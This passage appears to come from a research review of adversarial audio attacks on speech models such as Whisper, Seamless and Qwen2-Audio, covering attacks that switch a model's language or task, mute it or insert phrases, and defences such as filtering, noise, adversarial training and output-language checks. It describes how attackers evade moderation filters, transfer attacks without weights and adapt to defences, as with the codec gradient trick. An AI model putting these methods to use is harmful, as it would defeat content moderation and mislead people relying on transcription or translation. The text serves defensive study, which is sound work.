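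| Transcription instead of translation, Qwen2-Audio | 31 hours |

The estimate for universal language confusion assumes the same pace as Olivier and Raj's other attacks. They made 2,000 passes over 70 sentences, or 140,000 iterations. The estimate may well be too high, because language detection needs only one decoder step. If a rented graphics card costs $2 an hour, even the run for Qwen2-Audio would cost only $62.

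When speech is live, time limits an attacker more than money does, because the speaker finishes a sentence before the attacker can optimise a perturbation for it. Xie and colleagues' attack on live transcription avoids this delay by using a separately trained network, which produces three seconds of sound in 0.6 seconds. Nobody seems to have built a version that changes the language or task.

### Who could be harmed?

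Moderation of uploaded speech is probably the most realistic target. An uploader controls the file and has time to compute a perturbation, and a faint one wouldn't put off human listeners. A platform might transcribe uploads and search the text for hate speech. Olivier and Raj suggest that an uploader could evade such a filter by spoiling the transcript, and Raina and colleagues suggest muting the model for the same purpose, but neither group tested a moderation system.

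Language confusion would suit this purpose if the platform detected the language automatically. Switching Whisper to translation would be less useful, because an English-language filter could still recognise a threat in the translation.

Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter a YouTube video so that viewers can't get subtitles in their own language. They demonstrated untranslation on audio files but didn't upload a video to a real platform, which might compress the audio or use another model. Most uploaders want foreign viewers to understand them, so the attacker is more likely to be someone who reposts another person's video or intercepts a file before translation.

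The loudspeaker test only partly demonstrates an attack on live interpretation. The equipment Wu and colleagues describe includes a voice recorder but no interpreting app, so the test doesn't show how a live product would respond. An attacker would also have to stay close to the person speaking and play a loud noise after each sentence, before the translator stopped listening. Still, even one or two successful attacks could seriously harm someone who depends on a translator at a medical appointment.

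Speakers of languages with little training data face higher error rates under language confusion, and many have few other models to choose from. Zolkepli notes, for example, that nearly all the languages NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 covers are European. An operator who can't read Armenian may also fail to notice that an Armenian transcript is nonsense. This harm is inferred from the error rates, since none of the attack studies examined the effect on users.

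Olivier and Raj also mention data poisoning, in which altered recordings cause Whisper to produce bad transcripts that then become training data. Zolkepli reports that developers trained the newer models Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, and that NVIDIA included such transcripts in Granary, the dataset used to train Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet. These developers filter out suspicious transcripts, which would probably catch most nonsense. A fluent translation in the wrong language might get through, but nobody has shown that this poisoning attack works.

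The same methods could also protect privacy. Raina and colleagues point out that a muting sound could prevent automatic transcription of private conversations, and a language confusion perturbation might do the same less completely.

### Which current models have researchers tested?

The most popular open models are largely untested against attacks on language identification or task selection. The download counts in the table come from Zolkepli, except the count for Whisper's turbo version, which comes from its model card.

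| Model | Downloads a month | Known attacks on language or task |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 7.8 million | none |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.6 million | none |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | 568,000 | none |
| Seamless M4T v2 | 301,000 | untranslation |
| Canary-1B-v2 | 55,000 | none |
| Omnilingual ASR | no official copy on Hugging Face | none |

The other models with known attacks are Whisper medium, Seamless Expressive and Qwen2-Audio. There seem to be no published tests of this kind on hosted services such as OpenAI's or on Google's Gemini models.

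"None" in the table doesn't mean a model is safe. Researchers have attacked the turbo version's transcripts and have made a Canary model produce false translations. Canary is an obvious candidate for a task-switching attack because, as Raina and Gales note, it can both transcribe and translate, and it takes a task tag much like Whisper's.

Large-v3 and turbo have the same basic design as Whisper medium, so they probably share its weakness to some degree. An attacker might need a longer or louder sound, though. When Raina and colleagues made their muting sounds shorter or quieter, the attack's success dropped more with the larger Whisper models than with the smaller ones.

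### Attacks without the weights

No known attack that changes a model's language or task has worked without white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. The weights of Whisper, Seamless and Qwen2-Audio are public, so an attacker's main difficulty is knowing which model a service uses. Raina and colleagues found that a sound trained to stop one version of Whisper from transcribing is unlikely to work on versions it wasn't trained on, but they could train a single sound to work on several versions.

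Many companies fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights private. This secrecy may not prevent attacks, because Nafez and colleagues computed their attack on fine-tuned models using only the original open models. An attack on the language token might also transfer from an open model to its fine-tuned versions.

Attackers may need only part of a speech LLM. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) used only Qwen2-Audio's encoder to compute noise that makes the model misrecognize spoken commands. The attack by Ziv and colleagues also used only this encoder.

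Other attacks use one model to prepare audio for another. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* assumes an attacker who wants to spoil the transcript and has full access to a public stand-in model but none to the target. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes perturbations that keep a speech LLM generating text. They succeeded 81% to 87% of the time on the three models used to compute them, and the study also reports some success on other models.

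These results make it more plausible that an attacker could change the language or task without access to the model's weights, but the attacks behind them had easier goals. They only had to spoil a transcript, which almost any wrong words will do, whereas a task-switching attack has to produce a usable translation or transcript. Language confusion is probably the best candidate for an attack without the weights, since it only has to change one label. An easy first test would be to run Olivier's released recordings through large-v3 and count how often the detected language changes.

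## What protects a speech system against these attacks?

The easiest defence is to specify the spoken language instead of letting the model detect it. This removes the step that the language confusion attack targets, but it doesn't stop the other attacks. No tested defence stops all of them. Most tests also used an attacker who didn't know about the defence, so the results are probably too favourable.

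### Setting the language by hand

If the operator specifies the language, an attacker can't put the wrong language token in the prefix by altering the audio. The altered audio could still directly make the transcript worse, but probably not by much. When researchers edited the vectors of Whisper's encoder towards another language, the model still transcribed almost normally with the correct token.

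A correct setting didn't stop the untranslation attack or the similar attack on Qwen2-Audio, and it may not stop the sound that makes Whisper translate.

Setting the language takes no computing time, but the operator has to know which language the speaker is using. A clinic that has booked an appointment for a Lithuanian patient knows this, while a video platform usually doesn't. Guessing is risky because the wrong language token can ruin a transcript even without an attack.

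A shortlist of allowed languages is a possible compromise. Whisper's software already rules out every token except the language tokens during detection, and it could rule out unexpected languages in the same way. A Swiss broadcaster might allow only German, French, Italian and English. An attacker could no longer make Whisper label French speech as Serbian, but could still make it choose English.

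### Checking the language of the output

An operator can also run a text classifier on the output and raise an alarm if the language is wrong. This takes far less computing time than speech recognition. It should catch most successful task-switching attacks on Whisper, because each output was almost entirely in one language.

None of the attack studies tested this check as a defence, but the untranslation results come close to a test. Wu and colleagues used a text classifier to judge whether an attack on a single recording had succeeded, so an operator with the same classifier would catch every attack they counted as successful. Partly translated outputs, such as the one about Tom and Jerry, would probably pass as French, but they do much less harm.

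The check needs a reliable source for the expected language. A translation service has one because the user chooses the output language, but a transcription service that detects the language automatically may not. If an attack makes Whisper label Czech speech as Serbian and write something like Serbian, the check finds no mismatch between the text and the label. Olivier and Raj describe the attacked transcripts in languages with little training data as mostly nonsensical, so low classifier confidence might be a better warning sign than the language the classifier predicts.

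Speech that mixes languages causes a different problem. A correct transcript of a Malaysian conversation may contain both Malay and English, so the operator has to allow both. An attack that translates Malay speech into English would then pass the language check.

Names and short outputs give the classifier little evidence of which language they are in. "Tom Hanks" is the same in English and German, and "No" is a correct answer in English, Spanish and Italian. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma and colleagues ran a classifier on Qwen2-Audio's ordinary transcripts of English audiobooks. It gave English an average probability of 96.8%, even though the transcripts had only about five errors per hundred words. Short clips may account for much of the remaining 3%.

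The operator could skip outputs of one to three words, or combine several sentences before classifying them. Skipping short outputs may reduce protection against the universal untranslation sound only slightly, because the sound was also less reliable after such short sentences.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the model. When Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English into French, with no attack, the classifier gave French an average probability of 80.8%. For translations into Chinese, it gave Chinese an average of 63.0%. If these averages roughly equal the share of outputs in the right language, the check would flag about 1,900 of every 10,000 normal French translations. If ten in 10,000 recordings were attacks, only about one alarm in 190 would be due to an attack.

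Many of the other alarms would still be useful, because they would point to speech the model had failed to translate. Seamless should produce far fewer of them, since it very rarely leaves speech untranslated in normal use.

Detecting an attack doesn't correct the output, however. A moderation team can send a flagged video to a human reviewer, but a patient who depends on a live translator still has no translation.

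### Blocking words in the wrong language

The operator could instead stop the decoder from writing in the wrong language by setting the probability of that language's tokens to zero. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical for two reasons. First, tokens are often pieces of words, and it is hard to tell which language a piece belongs to. The piece "ment", for example, occurs in both English and French. Second, ordinary sentences contain foreign words and names, which the model could no longer write.

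Both objections are strong for English and German, but the first is weaker for languages with different scripts. Peng and colleagues showed that restricting output to Cyrillic tokens can work for Russian. Under attack, though, a model that can't use Latin letters might spell out the English words in Cyrillic instead of translating them, and nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

Liu and colleagues suggest suppressing the special tokens that some attacks on Whisper exploit. This could help against the muting attack, which depends on the end-of-text token. It wouldn't stop a task-switching attack, because that attacker wants ordinary English words as output.

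### Filtering and compressing the audio

Filters and compression run before the speech model and need little computing time. They are meant to damage the perturbation more than the speech. Wu and colleagues applied several of these defences to recordings from their untranslation attacks. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a cut-off, a band-pass filter keeps only those between two limits, and quantisation rounds every sample to one of a fixed number of levels.

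| Processing | Single-recording attacks that survived | Universal attacks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, 6 kHz | 81% | 93% |
| Low-pass filter, 1 kHz | 68% | 89% |
| Band-pass filter, 1 to 6 kHz | 62% | 98% |
| Band-pass filter, 0.25 to 1 kHz | 46% | 54% |
| Quantisation, 256 levels | 84% | 90% |
| Quantisation, 512 levels | 59% | 67% |
| MP3 compression | 48% | 78% |

The universal sound survived better in every test. It is much louder than the changes computed for a single recording, and Wu and colleagues trained it on many recordings, so it probably depends less on fine detail.

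In the two quantisation rows, rounding to 512 levels stopped more attacks than rounding to 256, even though it changes the audio less. The labels may be swapped.

Wu and colleagues don't report how the processing affected normal translations. The most effective filter removed everything above 1 kHz, while even an old telephone line carries speech up to about 3.4 kHz. Some attacks may have failed only because the model could no longer understand the speech, in which case the user still didn't get a proper translation.

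Low-pass filters had more effect on a muting attack. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) trained a sound to mute the smallest English-only version of Whisper. Without a filter, the sound stopped the model from transcribing any of the test recordings. A filter with a 7 kHz cut-off reduced this to 35% of recordings and barely changed the error rate on recordings without the sound. However, the model still got about 80% of the words wrong on the attacked recordings, compared with 56% on those without the sound.

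The best cut-off is also uncertain. With a cut-off of 5 kHz, which removes more of the sound, the attack silenced 55% of recordings. Wong and Shen ran most experiments only once, so this result may be due to chance. Mu-law compression, a method from telephony, had no effect.

### Adding noise

Whisper tolerates random noise much better than computed perturbations, so an operator can add noise to mask a perturbation, a defense called randomized smoothing. Olivier and Raj tested it on Whisper base (74 million parameters) against PGD attacks that aimed to make the transcript wrong.

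| Added noise (standard deviation) | WER, no attack | WER, attack at 40 dB | WER, attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise gave better results in every column. It prevented most of the damage but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. Larger versions of Whisper might lose less accuracy because they cope better with noise.

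Olivier and Raj didn't test smoothing against their language confusion attack. It could plausibly help, because that perturbation is even fainter. At a typical speech level, smoothing noise of 0.02 is about 36 times stronger than a perturbation at 45 dB. But the noise could also make Whisper misidentify the language more often even without an attack, especially for accents it already handles badly.

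Smoothing is less promising against sounds added before or after speech. Its mathematical guarantees cover only perturbations below a certain overall size, and the strongest task-switching sound can have peaks a hundred times larger than the noise.

Liu and colleagues also found that steady white noise hardly affected their attack sounds, which insert a phrase into the transcript. They had trained the sounds to survive such noise. Short clicks, claps or beeps over an attack sound noticeably reduced its success, and the researchers suggest that a server could add such bursts to the start of each recording. They give no figures, and they expect the bursts to harm the transcription of clean speech too.

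### Comparing recordings or models

One weakness of a universal sound is that the attacker reuses it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large service could check the first second of many incoming recordings for a sound that keeps recurring. This wouldn't help against a perturbation made for one recording, and notification chimes or air conditioning could cause false alarms. An attacker could also evade this check by training a new sound, though each one takes hours of computing.

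The service could also compare transcripts from two different models. Wong and Shen's muting sound, made for one English-only version of Whisper, silenced that version on 95% of recordings but never silenced a smaller version, so comparing their transcripts would make the attack obvious.

One of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations supports the same conclusion. They played a sound that made a Whisper-based voice assistant add "Give me a wrong answer" to the user's question. Zoom's transcription of the same conversation contained only the real question. This is stronger evidence that two models can respond differently to the same sound than that people wouldn't notice it, although Liu and colleagues use it to support the second claim.

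Running a second model of the same size roughly doubles the computation. Comparing the two models' outputs is harder for translation because two good translations can use different words. A service could instead transcribe the speech with the second model and raise an alarm if the first model's translation is nearly identical to the transcript. An attacker who knows both models could attack them at once, as Raina and colleagues did with several versions of Whisper.

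### Retraining the model or cleaning the audio

In adversarial training, developers compute attacks on a model and train it to give the correct transcripts anyway. This takes a lot of computation, but the finished model runs as fast as before. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares four versions of this method with four kinds of audio processing on Whisper-small. The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks.

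| Defence | No attack | Muting sound | PGD | Resynthesised speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.8% | 99.5% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training (four versions) | 5.7% to 5.9% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 67.2% to 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.8% | 7.6% | 15.5% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure (diffusion model) | 6.2% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 70.9% |
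| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 79.5% | 45.6% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the effect of the muting sound and added only about one error per hundred words on clean speech. This is encouraging because, of the attacks compared here, the muting sound is the most similar to the task-switching sounds. But nobody seems to have trained a model to resist attacks that change its language or task, and accuracy could fall further for languages with little training data.

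This protection can be narrow, as the last column shows. For that attack, the researchers converted each recording into the internal vectors of another speech model, altered the vectors and generated new speech from them, so there is no added signal for a filter to remove. People who transcribed the altered speech got only 5.5% of words wrong, while Whisper got more than half wrong under every defence.

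AudioPure, a diffusion-based purification system, adds noise to the recording and then reconstructs clean speech with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into natural audio. Wu and colleagues tested another such system, WavePurifier, against untranslation. Only 15% of the single-recording attacks and 30% of the universal ones still worked, the best result of any defence they tried.

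It was also by far the slowest, taking 39.3 seconds to purify an average clip of 7.5 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for the translation itself. That is too slow for live translation on similar hardware, but a platform could still purify a few suspicious uploads, such as those that fail the language check.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The results for the muting sound and for untranslation have a serious limitation. The researchers computed the attacks on the undefended model and added the defence afterwards. If *D* is the defence and *f* the speech model, this attacker minimises the first of these losses, while one who knows about the defence minimises the second:

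$$\text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{loss}\big(f(D(x+\delta))\big)$$

Suppose the operator filters out everything above 4 kHz. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter may put much of the perturbation there, where it will be deleted. An attacker who knows about it can include the filter in the gradient calculation, so that all the changes go into frequencies that survive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could do this, but they didn't try it.

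*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) studied codecs as a defence for the base version of Whisper. Codecs are programs that compress audio and reconstruct it. When the attacker didn't know about the codec and could change each sample by up to 0.001, MP3 cut the word error rate from 38.5% to 19.6%, and Mimi, a codec based on a neural network, cut it to 8.9%.

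They then gave the attacker knowledge of the codec and allowed larger changes. The first row below is an ordinary attack without a codec.

| Codec | WER, limit 0.005 | WER, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| MP3 | 59.2% | 104.7% |
| Opus | 21.9% | 32.6% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| DAC (neural) | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Mimi (neural) | 7.0% | 10.8% |

At the higher limit, MP3 gave no protection. The neural codecs still seemed to give excellent protection, but Prescott and colleagues found that this was partly because the attack was weak.

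A neural codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If the entries are 0 and 1, for example, 0.4 and 0.41 both become 0, so the small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attack in the table computed the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. The resulting gradient was such a poor guide to how to change the audio that the attack made little progress.

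Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the abrupt choice with a weighted average while computing the attack. For a vector *r* and codebook entries *e*<sub>j</sub>, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, the value 0.4 becomes about 0.45, and this output changes smoothly with the input. Lowering τ to 0.1 brings the output to 0.12, closer to the codec's real output of 0. The attacker starts with a high τ to get a useful gradient, then gradually lowers τ. The finished perturbation then goes through the real codec.

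This attack produced substantially higher error rates, especially at the compression settings that had looked best against the unaware attacker, so the earlier tests were a poor basis for choosing a setting. Prescott and colleagues add that stronger attacks than theirs are possible.

The same question applies to randomized smoothing, since Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attacker allowed for the noise it adds.

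Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual attention patterns inside speech LLMs, because their attack makes the model attend more to the audio. When they weakened that part of the attack to avoid detection, the detector found only 69% of the altered recordings, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues trained their attack sounds to survive loudspeakers, echoes and background noise, and the sounds inserted the chosen phrase in 91.5% of recordings made through the air. This training also prepares a sound for many of the filters and noises an operator might add as a defence, even if the attacker did not intend it to.

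Knowing the defence helps an attacker much less when the defence checks the output language. An attacker who wants Seamless to leave English untranslated can't also make the text look German. To pass the check, the attacker would have to force a false German translation instead, which is harder to do with a faint perturbation.
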